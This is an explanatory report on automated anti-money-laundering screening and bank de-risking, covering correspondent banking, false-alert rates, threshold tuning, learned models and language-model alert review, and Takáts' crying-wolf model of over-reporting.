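# Automated anti-money-laundering screening and the de-risking of regions and populations

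## What banks must check, how money crosses borders, and what de-risking means

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks to identify their customers, watch their payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Money laundering means passing off the proceeds of crime as honest income. The same rules cover the financing of terrorism, which may involve legally earned money. Large banks do much of this work with software that flags unusual payments and compares names with lists of sanctioned people. Since the early 2010s, many of them have also ended or restricted their business with foreign banks, firms that send migrants' money home, and other groups of customers they regard as risky, which bankers and officials call de-risking. Large international banks mostly blame the AML rules for this, but the body that sets the global AML standards says banks had several other reasons to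 withdraw.

### The duties of a bank

That body is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which governments set up in 1989. It writes recommendations, which governments turn into national law, and then assesses how well each country has done so. It does not supervise banks itself. If a country falls short, the FATF may add it to the grey list, its public list of countries under increased monitoring. Listing does not formally ban transactions. The current recommendations were set out in FATF (2012) and have been amended since, as recently as June 2026.

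In the United States, for example, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to have a written AML programme with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit, according to *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain at least the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. It then carries out customer due diligence, which means checking who the customer is and what the account is for, so that it knows roughly what kinds of payment to expect. The bank checks customers it rates as higher risk more closely at the start and reviews them more often afterwards.

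Transaction monitoring depends on those expectations. Large banks use software that flags unusual payments by applying rules or a learned model. Separate name screening software compares the names of customers and payees with lists of sanctioned or high-risk people. Both kinds of software produce alerts, which a person or another program reviews. An alert on legitimate activity is called a false positive. If suspicion remains after the review, the bank files a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the authorities about possible crime. In the United States, banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and money transfer firms must report those of $2,000 or more.

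The legal test for suspicion is broad. A transaction meets it, even without evidence of a crime, if it is not of a type the customer would normally make and the bank, after examining the facts, knows of no reasonable explanation for it.

How closely a bank should check a customer depends on the risk. Under its risk-based approach, the FATF wants more checks where the risk of laundering is higher and accepts fewer where it is lower. FATF (2014) stated that this approach does not imply "zero failure", and the FATF has since told supervisors to respond to lapses in proportion to their seriousness. Name screening for sanctions leaves less room for judgement, because a bank cannot justify paying a person on a sanctions list merely by showing that the sum is small and the risk looks low. In February 2025 the FATF amended its standards to require countries to allow and encourage simpler checks in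 lower-risk areas.

Banks have found the approach hard to apply. Those interviewed for *Correspondent banking* (2016), a report by the central bankers' Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, said they were very unsure what they had to do to avoid a penalty.

### One transfer of $200

A worker in the United States who wants to send $200 to family in Liberia might take the cash to a grocery store that acts as agent for a money transfer operator, a firm that sends small sums abroad for individuals and needs a bank account to do so. Sending $200 cost an average of 6.5%, or $13, worldwide in early 2025 (Smets, *Cross-border payments*, 2025). The G20 group of large economies wants to cut the average to 3% by the end of 2030, but *Enhancing cross-border payments* (Lammer, Rees and colleagues, 2025) found modest progress so far on the group's payment targets.

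The store takes the money and the operator's headquarters screens the transfer. US law generally requires the operator to collect the sender's details only for transfers of $3,000 or more, but Treasury officials told GAO that most firms ask for identification well below that. A single $200 transfer is also far below the $2,000 threshold for a suspicious activity report, but the law adds related transactions together, so ten such transfers that look like parts of one scheme would reach it.

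The operator now instructs its partner firm in Liberia to pay, and the family can collect the cash, often before any money has moved between the two firms. The firms later offset the transfers made in each direction over some period, and whichever firm owes the balance pays it. When the partner is in a poor country, the U.S. firm normally owes the balance. The worker's $200 therefore goes abroad as a small part of a much larger payment, which has to go through banks.

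The operator's bank probably has no account relationship with the Liberian firm's bank. It turns to a correspondent bank, one that holds an account for a foreign bank and makes payments for it. The foreign bank is the respondent bank. Garratt, Koo Wilkens and Shin (2024), in *Next generation correspondent banking*, work through the steps for a company in the United States that pays a Korean supplier, and the same steps serve here:

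1. The operator's bank pays the correspondent inside the United States, through the accounts that banks hold at the Federal Reserve.
2. The correspondent adds the sum to the respondent's account on its own books.
3. The respondent sees the credit and adds the same value to the account of the paying firm in Liberia.

Banks send money across borders by changing entries in their ledgers and messaging each other about the changes, without physically moving any money. If a respondent loses its correspondent account, the entry in step 2 can no longer be made, so the respondent can't receive dollars this way. It may still reach the system through another bank that has kept an account, an arrangement called nested correspondent banking, but this adds another bank to the chain and another round of checks.

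There are plenty of checks already:

| Firm | Its own customer | What it checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money transfer operator | The worker | Identity; name against sanctions lists; pattern of past transfers |
| Operator's bank | The operator | Licences and AML programme; activity on the account; names in the payment message |
| Correspondent bank | The respondent bank | Its business, reputation, supervision and AML controls; names in the message again |
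| Respondent bank | The paying firm | Identity and account activity; names in the message again |
| Paying firm | The family | Identity of whoever collects the cash |

Each bank does its own screening in turn, which Garratt and colleagues say duplicates effort and causes delay. If a bank late in the chain finds a problem, the others have to undo steps they have already taken. Banks have little choice but to screen separately, because each is legally responsible for its own compliance.

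The banks in the middle also know the least about the people at either end. The operator's bank sees a firm that pays out large pooled sums of other people's money, and it has never met the worker. The correspondent is one step further away. In June 2015 the FATF said that correspondents do not routinely have to know their customers' customers. They must examine the respondent itself, including any past investigation for laundering, and the respondent's clients only in some high-risk cases. A year later the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures still found banks that believed they had to know their customers' customers and were unsure when and in how much detail. Their caution is understandable. A correspondent may face legal liability and damage to its reputation when a respondent breaks the AML rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent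 Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* (2022).

FATF (2025) also revised Recommendation 16, its rule on the information that must accompany a payment, to make it clearer who is sending and who is receiving the money. The revision puts new duties on the recipient's bank or paying firm, which must use the information for its own compliance checks, as Mondaq's *FATF revises AML standards for certain funds transfers* explains. Countries have until the end of 2030 to prepare, and the FATF opened a consultation on draft guidance in June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026).

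A corridor is a one-way route for payments from one country to another, such as from the United States to Liberia. Researchers measure the network by counting active correspondents, the banks that exchange payment messages in a given corridor. They count a bank once for each corridor, so one bank that leaves twenty corridors appears as twenty lost correspondents.

### De-risking, closure for cause and debanking

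In October 2014 the FATF defined de-risking as ending or restricting business with clients or categories of clients in order to "avoid, rather than manage, risk". It objected to banks dropping whole classes of customer without seriously weighing each customer's risk. It also called it "a misconception" to treat de-risking as exclusively an AML matter, and listed other motives: concerns about profit, rules on bank capital and soundness, anxiety after the financial crisis, and reputation.

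This definition depends on the bank's reason for closing an account, which outsiders can seldom see. A closed account looks the same in the data whether the bank feared a fine, wanted to use its capital elsewhere or had caught the customer in a lie. Other definitions partly assume the cause. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large global banks, and its co-authors tied the word to stricter policies against financial crime, which makes financial-crime rules the cause of de-risking by definition. GAO's looser definition covers banks that act to, "among other things," avoid perceived regulatory concerns. Figures for de-risking are therefore hard to compare across sources, and some of the disagreement about its causes comes from differences in definition.

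Closing one account for cause is different from de-risking. The FATF standards require a bank to end its relationship with a customer whose laundering risk it cannot control. In a survey for GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), 40 of the 86 responding banks that had money transfer firms as customers said they had closed at least one such account for laundering-related reasons between 2014 and 2016. A common reason was that the customer had not supplied information the bank needed. These closures must often have been for cause, but a bank that wants to drop small money transfer operators can also ask them for more paperwork than they can produce and then record the same reason.

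"Debanking" is a broader and more political term than "de-risking". People use it for almost any loss of a bank account, and in the United States especially for closures they attribute to a customer's politics, religion or lawful but unpopular trade. The two overlap when a bank drops a customer to protect its reputation, which the FATF lists as a motive for de-risking. A Somali money transfer firm and an American political group may both say their bank has debanked them, but evidence about one case is of little use in understanding the other.

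### How the dispute developed

American authorities enforced AML rules more heavily after the 2008 financial crisis, and by GAO's count they collected over $5 billion for Bank Secrecy Act violations between 2009 and 2015. In the early 2010s, banks in poorer countries began to complain that banks in richer ones were cutting them off. The FATF issued a statement on the problem in October 2014 and two more in 2015. That November, G20 leaders approved a plan to measure the withdrawal, clarify what regulators expected, help the affected countries and improve due diligence tools. In 2016 a US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told banks that it did not encourage them to close whole categories of accounts without considering each customer. In 2022 the Congressional Research Service could not tell whether that guidance had changed anything. Debate in the United States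 then turned to banks' treatment of domestic customers. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking", which told regulators to remove reputation risk from their guidance to banks, and the dispute continued into 2026.

The usual account of de-risking is a chain of causes. Screening software raises many alerts on honest customers. A bank can face a heavy penalty for missing a launderer but loses little by wrongly rejecting a customer. Closing an account is then cheaper than monitoring it, especially when the customer is small or comes from a country with a bad reputation. As a result, whole regions and populations lose access to payments or pay more for them. If all of this held, de-risking would be a large real-world case of an optimizer that shifts burdens onto parties its objective leaves out. An objective is the quantity that a decision-maker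 or program is set to maximize or minimize.

The number of active correspondent banks fell after 2011, but it is not settled how much of the fall anti-money-laundering rules caused. Banks were also shrinking after the financial crisis and dropping low-margin business, and they might have left many of the same places even under laxer rules. The role of screening software is even less certain, and the FATF did not include it among the motives for de-risking that it listed in 2014.

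## How screening software turns payments into alerts

An alert is the first step from screening to lost access. A person normally reviews it before the bank acts, so an alert alone does not close an account. But reviews cost money, and the software's settings determine how many alerts there are and which customers they concern.

### From risk score to report

A bank first gives each customer a risk score. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) describes this as a function that turns what the bank knows about a customer into a level such as low, medium or high. Typical inputs are the customer's country, occupation and banking products. In an invented scorecard, each of these three inputs might earn zero to three points. A teacher with a savings account scores one, while a law-abiding, self-employed car exporter who wires money to a country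 the bank regards as high-risk scores eight.

There is little published evidence on how well such scores predict laundering. Jensen and Iosifidis found that the studies with labelled customers used small data sets. One of these studies fitted a model to 181 customers of a Mexican institution, each already labelled high or low risk, and held none back for testing.

Monitoring rules, which are if-then statements about payments, come next. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical rule that flags more than N transactions to new payees within T days. If N is 5 and T is 7, the sixth payment to a new payee in a week raises an alert. The rule is meant to catch money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. It can also catch someone who has just moved house and is paying a removal firm, a plumber and a new landlord.

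Launderers can adapt to a rule once they know or guess it. US banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000, for example, so launderers split large sums into smaller deposits. Banks then add rules to detect the splitting, but an honest shopkeeper who deposits the day's takings every evening may trigger these rules too.

Transaction monitoring normally looks at payments that have already gone through, but sanctions name screening has to stop a forbidden payment beforehand. It has to match names that are spelled differently, because a name can change when written in another language or alphabet. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, gives the example of Abd al-Rahman, which becomes Abdurrahman in Turkish. One simple way to compare the two is to ignore spaces and hyphens, count the letters they share in the same order, double that number and divide by the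 total number of letters. Each spelling has 11 letters and they share nine, so the score is 18/22, or 82 out of 100. This pair would raise an alert at a threshold of 80 but not at 85.

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, used a more elaborate measure with a threshold of 85. The test included 1,200 invented customers representing people on the British and European Union sanctions lists, some under altered names. The software raised an alert for every exact match, but for only 69% of the customers with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. A second method, which compares numerical representations of names instead of their letters, raised this to 74%. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have produced more alerts on people who merely have a similar name.

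Banks handle alerts differently. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes the process at one European bank, based on 23 interviews in 2020 and 2021. The bank ran its transactions through 70 to 100 rules and collected the alerts in batches. Coordinators estimated how many staff each batch needed and gave each investigator a list with a deadline. The investigator either closed an alert or passed it to a more specialised team, which could combine several alerts into one case. That team then closed the case or filed a suspicious activity report.

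In the first review of a name alert, an analyst checks only whether the customer's date of birth matches one on the sanctions list and whether the customer's name is different from the listed name or just another spelling of it. If neither check clears the customer, the alert goes to a second-level investigator.

Banks can also ask the customer. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that a bank may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, as long as it does not reveal that a report exists.

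Few alerts lead to a law enforcement investigation. Older estimates cited by Gerlings and Constantiou suggest that about 5% of investigated alerts led to a report and about 10% of reports led to a law enforcement investigation, or roughly one for every 200 alerts investigated.

### Why most alerts are false

Illicit payments are rare, so even a fairly accurate rule will mostly flag honest ones. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 payments are illicit, and that a bank can choose between two versions of a rule:

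| | First rule | Looser rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illicit payments caught | 80% | 90% |
| Honest payments flagged | 0.5% | 2% |
| True alerts | 80 | 90 |
| False alerts | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 98.4% | 99.6% |

The looser rule adds 10 true alerts and about 15,000 false ones, or about 1,500 false alerts for each extra illicit payment it flags. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing those 1,500 alerts takes 250 hours.

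In general, let b be the share of payments that are illicit, c the share of illicit payments a rule catches, and f the share of honest payments it flags. The share of alerts that are true is then

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

When very few payments are illicit, a rule must flag only a tiny share of honest payments, or false alerts will far outnumber true ones. If 100 of a million payments are illicit and a rule catches 80 of them, it can flag only 80 honest payments, or about one in 12,500, for half of its alerts to be true.

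The result is sensitive to b. With 1,000 illicit payments in the million instead of 100, the first rule's false share drops from 98.4% to 86%. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) tests monitoring models on synthetic data with roughly that higher rate. A real bank does not know its own rate because it cannot count the laundering it has missed.

The invented 98.4% resembles figures that have circulated for years, but only because of the inputs. Jensen and Iosifidis repeat an estimate that over 98% of alerts can be false, and Gerlings and Constantiou repeat one of 95–98%. Both estimates are now out of date. In August 2026, Nahimana and Gaba still wrote that false-alert rates above 90–95% were frequently reported, but they also took this from earlier work.

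Newer figures from a live system are much lower. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the Singapore bank OCBC, report that analysts there confirmed 61% of the alerts from the bank's old rules for finding money mules and 89% of those from a learned model, so 39% and 11% were false. Mules are a narrower target than laundering in general, and a confirmed alert here means one that an analyst agreed with. Even so, the false share is clearly not always 98%. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) reports another test, in which a baseline of rules and thresholds caught 78% of the suspicious alerts, but 82% of what it escalated was false.

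A bank can also get a low false-positive rate by flagging very little. At a strict threshold, Nahimana and Gaba's best single model raised 72 alerts on their test data, of which 64 were correct. The other 11% were false, the same share as at OCBC. But about one payment in 1,000 in this data is illicit, so the 1.43 million test payments must have included roughly 1,400 illicit ones, and the model missed about 95% of them. The rate at which analysts confirm alerts doesn't reflect these misses because it covers only what the software flagged.

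### Setting the threshold

Tuning a threshold means choosing a point on this trade-off. Suppose a rule flags customers who pay in more than $9,000 in cash in a week. The bank samples alerts just above that threshold and checks how many were worth reviewing. It also samples customers just below it, say between $8,000 and $9,000, and has reviewers examine them as if they had raised alerts. Compliance staff call these above-the-line and below-the-line testing. The bank has grounds to raise the threshold if almost none of the alerts just above it were worth reviewing, but the threshold is too high if reviewers find suspicious activity below it.

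The consultancy Protiviti's *Tuning Suspicious Transaction Monitoring Scenarios* recommends running the altered thresholds in a separate test system and comparing the resulting alerts with known warning signs and with the suspicious activity reports the bank has filed. This is sensible but has two weaknesses. Both samples come from near an existing threshold, so they will miss laundering that no rule covers. Comparing alerts with the bank's past reports also partly tests the thresholds against the bank's own earlier judgment of what is suspicious.

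The number of reviewers also matters. OCBC's model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and the analysts can investigate about 100. The bank set the alert threshold at a score of 0.8, where a standard measure called F1 was highest. F1 combines the share of alerts that are true with the share of true cases caught. The threshold also happened to produce a queue the analysts could handle. Nahimana and Gaba treat review capacity as the limiting factor in any monitoring system, however accurate it is.

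Supervisors dislike thresholds set to match the available staff. US examiners test transactions above and below the threshold, and regulators have taken action against institutions where staffing levels determined the test results, according to BankersOnline's *Standards for effective AML transaction testing* (2019).

The New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, usually known as Part 504, took effect in January 2017. It requires a bank to base its monitoring rules and thresholds on an assessment of its own risks and to test the system before and after launch. The bank must also document the thresholds and the assumptions behind them in easily understood terms, record how staff decide which alerts lead to a report, and keep checking whether the rules and thresholds still make sense. Similar duties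 apply to name screening. The board or a senior officer must confirm each year that the bank complies.

The first draft was stricter and would have forbidden a bank to change its system to file fewer reports, or because it lacked the staff to review all the alerts. *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021) notes that banks disputed many of the draft's requirements. The department dropped the ban and instead required banks to document any part of the system that needs material improvement and what they are doing about it. It also limited the list of required features to those that apply to each bank, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance* (2016). A New York bank that raises a threshold because its reviewers can't keep up therefore doesn't break an explicit ban, but it still has to show that the system is "reasonably designed"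 to detect suspicious activity.

Part 504 sets no particular threshold and does not limit the share of alerts that may be false. *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), also concentrates on procedure. Under this guidance, banks should review their monitoring at least once a year, document the thresholds and get a senior official's approval for changes.

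US federal rules on AML programmes may soon change. FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, acknowledges in a summary that the existing rules contain no standards for whether a programme is effective. The proposed replacement, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (FinCEN, 2026), would have banks direct more resources to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators would take major action over how it ran the programme only for significant or systemic failures. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July 2026, and in late October Morrison Foerster still described the agencies' rules as proposed.

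If regulators adopt these rules, banks could more safely raise alert thresholds for customers they consider low-risk, because an isolated miss would matter less. Customers with a high risk score might trigger as many alerts as before, or more, because banks are supposed to shift the freed resources toward them. FinCEN also encourages banks to judge customer relationships case by case and avoid broad de-risking.

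In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing the risk of error in models and withdrew a 2021 statement on AML models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) should cover a learned model that scores customers for laundering risk. It excludes simple deterministic rules, and therefore most of the older if-then rules. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover language models that review alerts. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring it. The regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

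### What a learned model learns from

A monitoring rule usually tests one feature at a time. A learned model combines many. OCBC's model consists of a large number of small decision trees and uses 280 features, such as how much money passes straight through an account and how the last seven days compare with the last 180. It estimates the probability that a customer is a mule and raises an alert if the estimate is high enough. In the notation of Jensen and Iosifidis, the model estimates

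F(x) = P(y = 1 | x),

where x stands for the features and y is 1 if the bank should report the activity. The software raises an alert when F(x) reaches the threshold.

A better model can reduce both missed cases and false alerts, whereas tuning reduces one at the expense of the other. When OCBC moved from rules to the learned model, alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. The confirmation rates imply that confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33.

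The trouble is with y. To train such a model, a bank needs past cases with the right answer attached, and it seldom has them. Official investigations can take months, and the bank rarely learns how they ended. Banks therefore tend to use their own decisions as the answers: customers whom they reported, or whom an analyst judged suspicious, count as launderers, and the rest count as honest. But a customer normally gets a positive label only if something raised an alert first. What the model learns to predict is closer to

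P(labelled | x) = P(flagged | x) × P(confirmed | flagged, x).

If the old rules never flagged a certain pattern of payments, the model learns to treat that pattern as harmless, however much laundering it contains.

Suppose, for example, that 100 customers launder money through cash deposits and another 100 through false invoices. The old rules flag 50 of the first group and 5 of the second, and analysts confirm all 55. The resulting labels show ten times as many cash launderers as invoice launderers, though the two groups are the same size. The other 95 invoice launderers are labeled as honest customers, so a model trained on this data learns not to flag them.

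OCBC's labels are better than this because some come from outside the bank. A customer counts as a mule if the police have issued a seizure order or a bank investigator has confirmed the case. The seizure orders still rest on suspicion, but not only the bank's. The training data had 1,680 mules and only 496 customers whom investigators had cleared. To make the mix more realistic, Zhang and colleagues added unlabelled customers as negatives until there were five negatives for every mule. That implies about 8,400 negatives, including some 7,900 customers nobody had investigated. Few of them are likely to be mules, so the effect on average accuracy is probably small. Any loss of accuracy would be concentrated in the kinds of mule that neither the police nor the bank has noticed.

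The model also uses past suspicion as evidence. OCBC's features include the number of police orders a customer has received, and payments to and from people a bank has filed a report on. A customer can therefore look riskier because of a report about someone else, even if that report was mistaken. Such links are surely informative on the whole, since mules deal with other criminals. But the bank feeds confirmed cases back into its watchlist and its training labels, so an analyst's mistake about one customer can affect the scores of the people that customer dealt with. Any unevenness in whom the bank flagged before could carry over into later scores in the same way.

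There is a reasonable defence of using past reports as labels. Gerlings and Constantiou point out that the FATF asks banks to report suspicious transactions, and does not ask them to predict how an investigation will end. A model that reproduces the judgement of good investigators is then doing the job the law gives it. I find this convincing as a point about legal duty, but it makes

 the model only as good as the reports it copies. A high score on such labels shows agreement with the bank's earlier practice, and some of those reports were themselves mistaken.

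Banks can partly get around the problem. They can investigate a random sample of customers who raised no alert, which is expensive but produces labels that do not depend on the old rules. They can also use software that looks for unusual behaviour without any labels, though most unusual behaviour is innocent. Nahimana and Gaba combined such software with their learned model. Alerts fell from 72 to 65 and true alerts from 64 to 59, so the combination found nothing extra overall. A study in Jensen and Iosifidis's review looked for leads among unlabelled suppliers to a company on trial for laundering. Investigators had identified 23 of the company's 335 suppliers as colluders. The researchers trained models as if the other 312 were honest, then treated any that a model classed as colluders as possible hidden ones.

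Some banks keep their rules and use a learned model to score the alerts those rules produce. At the European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, a model scored alerts from the simpler rules from 1 to 100. In one trial, the bank automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%. A dedicated team evaluated the closed alerts. This approach spares some honest customers an investigation, but it cannot find laundering that the rules missed.

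### Language models that review alerts

OCBC uses a language model to explain alerts to analysts. After the learned model flags a customer, the language model receives the ten features that most affected the score and writes a short explanation. It is instructed not to cite anything else or speculate. It runs on the bank's own hardware, so customer data stays inside the bank. Analysts said the explanations made alerts less tiring to sort through. They still make the decision, but an explanation that lists only the features behind the score might also make them more inclined to agree with it.

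Letting a language model clear alerts is a bigger step. Huyut mentions several recent studies of language models used in production to check identity documents and screen names, but all used private data. Huyut's own test, from November 2026, used public sanctions lists and invented customers. Huyut gave three language models that a bank can run on its own machines each alert, the customer's details, the full list entry and a written policy. The models could clear a customer only if there was clear evidence that the customer was not the listed person. Huyut compared them with a simple rule that cleared a customer whenever their date of birth conflicted with the one on the list.

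The language models sent fewer innocent customers to a second-level investigator than the simple rule did, between 0.6 and 16.9 of every 1,000 screened compared with 24.4. They did better because, unlike the rule, they could distinguish between similar names. The test set contained many deliberately difficult names, so these rates would not apply to a bank's ordinary customers.

The models also cleared 1.6% to 2.2% of the sanctioned people who had raised an alert, while the simple rule cleared none, so the test does not show that the models are about as safe as the rule. These figures exclude 21 invented customers whose dates of birth were wrong because of a programming error. With them included, the models missed 1.5% to 2.2% and the rule missed 1.8%. One model treated small discrepancies in dates as proof of a different person, another treated typing errors or a changed word order as a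 different name, and the third sometimes cleared people despite recommending escalation in its explanation. Huyut concludes that a bank should use such models only behind a fixed check on dates, and should pass every doubt about a name to a person.

In this test, the earlier matching step missed more sanctioned people than the language models did. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200, so better review of alerts could not have caught them. The models then cleared between 17 and 25 others.

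Monitoring alerts are harder to judge than name alerts because there is no list entry to compare the customer with. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* found that language models alone were not competitive at judging them. A system that combined a language model with evidence retrieval and checks on the model's reasoning reached an F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.56 for a model that analyses networks of payments and 0.29 for the rules.

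From July 2027, European Union law will require "meaningful human intervention" when a bank uses AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or whether to check the customer more or less closely. The customer will also be able to ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. It is less clear whether a program that only clears or escalates alerts makes such a decision.

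## Why a missed case costs a bank more than a false alarm

A bank sets its alert threshold partly according to what each kind of mistake costs it. If it misses a launderer, the authorities may later fine or prosecute it. If it reports an honest customer, it wastes some staff time and may lose the customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built the first formal model of money laundering enforcement around this imbalance. Takáts argues that very heavy fines lead banks to cry wolf by reporting so much that the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter.

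### The crying wolf model

The model has two players, a government and a bank, and a single payment that may or may not be laundering. The government wants to limit the harm that laundering does. The bank wants to maximize its profit, and only the bank can examine the payment closely. Both care only about average gains and losses, so a 1% chance of a $100 fine is as bad as losing $1 for certain. Events run in this order:

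1. Chance determines whether the payment is laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to monitor the payment. If it does, it receives a signal, which is either high (suspicious) or low.
3. The bank decides whether to report. A bank that has not monitored cannot report, because the form asks for details it doesn't have.
4. The government sees whether there is a report, but not the signal behind it, and decides how hard to investigate.
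5. If the government proves laundering and the bank did not report the payment, it fines the bank.

The bank is never certain. Let α be the share of payments that are laundering and δ the precision of the signal, meaning the chance that it is right. A laundering payment gives a high signal with probability δ, and an honest payment gives one with probability 1 − δ. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of laundering after each signal:

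P(laundering | high) = αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

P(laundering | low) = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

The first is the earlier formula for the share of alerts that are true, with a high signal in place of an alert. The second is the same formula but uses a low signal instead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of payments are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Of 10,000 payments, 100 are laundering and 9,900 are honest. The signal is high for 90 of the laundering payments and 990 of the honest ones, so only 8.3% of the 1,080 payments with a high signal are laundering. The other 8,920 payments have a low signal, and 10 of them, or 0.11%, are laundering.

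Suppose that the government uncovers half of all unreported laundering, and that a report costs the bank $50. (Takáts cites a FinCEN estimate that a report takes a compliance officer between half an hour and three hours.) If the fine is F, not reporting a payment with a high signal costs the bank 0.083 × 0.5 × F on average, so reporting is cheaper once F passes $1,200. For a payment with a low signal, reporting is cheaper only once F passes $89,200.

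| Fine for unreported laundering | What the bank reports | Chance that a reported payment is laundering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below $1,200 | Nothing | No reports |
| $1,200 to $89,200 | Payments with a high signal | 8.3% |
| Above $89,200 | Every payment | 1% |

At a fine of $100,000, not reporting a payment that is almost certainly innocent costs the bank $56 on average. Reporting it costs $50, so the bank reports it, along with all its other payments. The chance that a reported payment is laundering then drops back to 1%, which the government already knew before the bank screened anything. Investigators with time for 1,080 cases would find 90 launderers if the bank reported selectively, but only about 11 if it reported everything and they picked cases at random.

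This result depends on two assumptions about information. First, a bank in the model can choose whether to file a report, but it can't convey how suspicious the payment looked. If banks attached a reliable score to each report, investigators could start with the most suspicious payments. Second, the government can't find out afterwards how suspicious the payment looked to the bank, so it can't punish the bank for reporting one that looked innocent at the time.

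The lower limit of $1,200 holds only if monitoring is free. In this example, a bank that does not monitor pays an average of 0.005F in fines per payment. Monitoring and reporting the high signals cuts that to 0.0005F but adds an average of $5.40 per payment for reports, plus the cost of monitoring. Each dollar spent on monitoring a payment raises the lower limit by about $222 and leaves the upper limit unchanged. The two limits would meet if monitoring cost $396 per payment, and if it cost more, no fine would produce selective reporting.

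The fixed 50% chance of discovery is also a simplification. In the full model, the government chooses its own effort and investigates in proportion to the chance of laundering. With the probabilities above, it would put about 74 times as much effort into a reported payment as into an unreported one. Even if it uncovered the truth about nearly every reported payment, the chance of discovery for an unreported one would be little more than 1%. The limits would then be at least $45,000 and $3.3 million, so the dollar amounts in the table shouldn't be used to set real fines. The pattern is the same, though. Takáts draws it as a curve on which prosecutions first rise with fines, then fall back to where they would be with no reports at all. At that point society is worse off than with no fines, because the bank is paying for monitoring and reports that help nobody.

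Some of the model's implications are counterintuitive. When laundering becomes more harmful, the fine should fall, because the government investigates more and that already raises the bank's risk. Cheaper reporting encourages over-reporting. If software cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $8,920. A more accurate signal discourages over-reporting. At 99% precision and $50 a report, the bank would stay selective until the fine reached about $980,000. Screening software can change both the cost of a report and the accuracy of the signal, so automation could either cause over-reporting or prevent it.

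The model's measure of social welfare includes the harm from laundering and the costs of monitoring, reporting and investigating, but not the harm to customers whom the bank wrongly reports. Takáts does mention one such customer, the former presidential candidate Bob Dole. The bank in the model can monitor and report customers but cannot turn them away. The model therefore explains defensive reporting, in which banks file weakly founded reports to avoid a penalty for not reporting, but does not by itself explain de-risking.

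### What the authorities punish

Takáts assumes that the government fines banks only for failing to report, which seems to match the law. American authorities do not fine banks for reporting legal transactions, and banks in Italy face no formal punishment for over-reporting, according to dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*. US federal law is also meant to protect banks from lawsuits by customers they have reported, as Unger and van Waarden (2009) note in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*. A false report costs the bank mainly staff time and any business it loses.

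Supervisors could at least look for excessive reporting, though that is still far from penalizing it. Gara and Pauselli (2020), in *Looking at ‘Crying Wolf’ from a Different Perspective*, built a statistical model of how many reports Italian banks file, given their business and the local risk of laundering. The model is meant to identify banks that report too much as well as those that report too little.

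Real penalties differ from those in the model because American law punishes a bank for inadequate systems, not for each launderer it misses. Takáts treats the two kinds of penalty as much the same, since the test of a system is whether it catches what later turns out to be suspicious. The case of U.S. Bank, a large American bank, is a good test of this view because its offence concerned the number of alerts.

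U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts its monitoring software raised, based on how many staff were available to review them. The bank had acknowledged this risk in internal documents since at least 2005, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In December 2009 the bank's AML officer warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and that a regulator could easily argue for more reviews. When the bank tested samples of transactions that had not triggered alerts, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them. In its agreement with the department, the bank accepted that it had willfully failed to maintain an adequate programme from at least 2009 until 2014, and that the caps on alerts were part of the failure.

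The penalties against U.S. Bancorp announced in February 2018 came to $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The Federal Reserve (2018) listed a forfeiture of $528 million to the Justice Department, $75 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and $185 million to FinCEN. These add up to more than the total because they overlap. FinCEN, for instance, took $70 million for the Treasury and counted other payments toward the rest. FinCEN said the bank had capped alerts "rather than invest resources to investigate suspicious activity".

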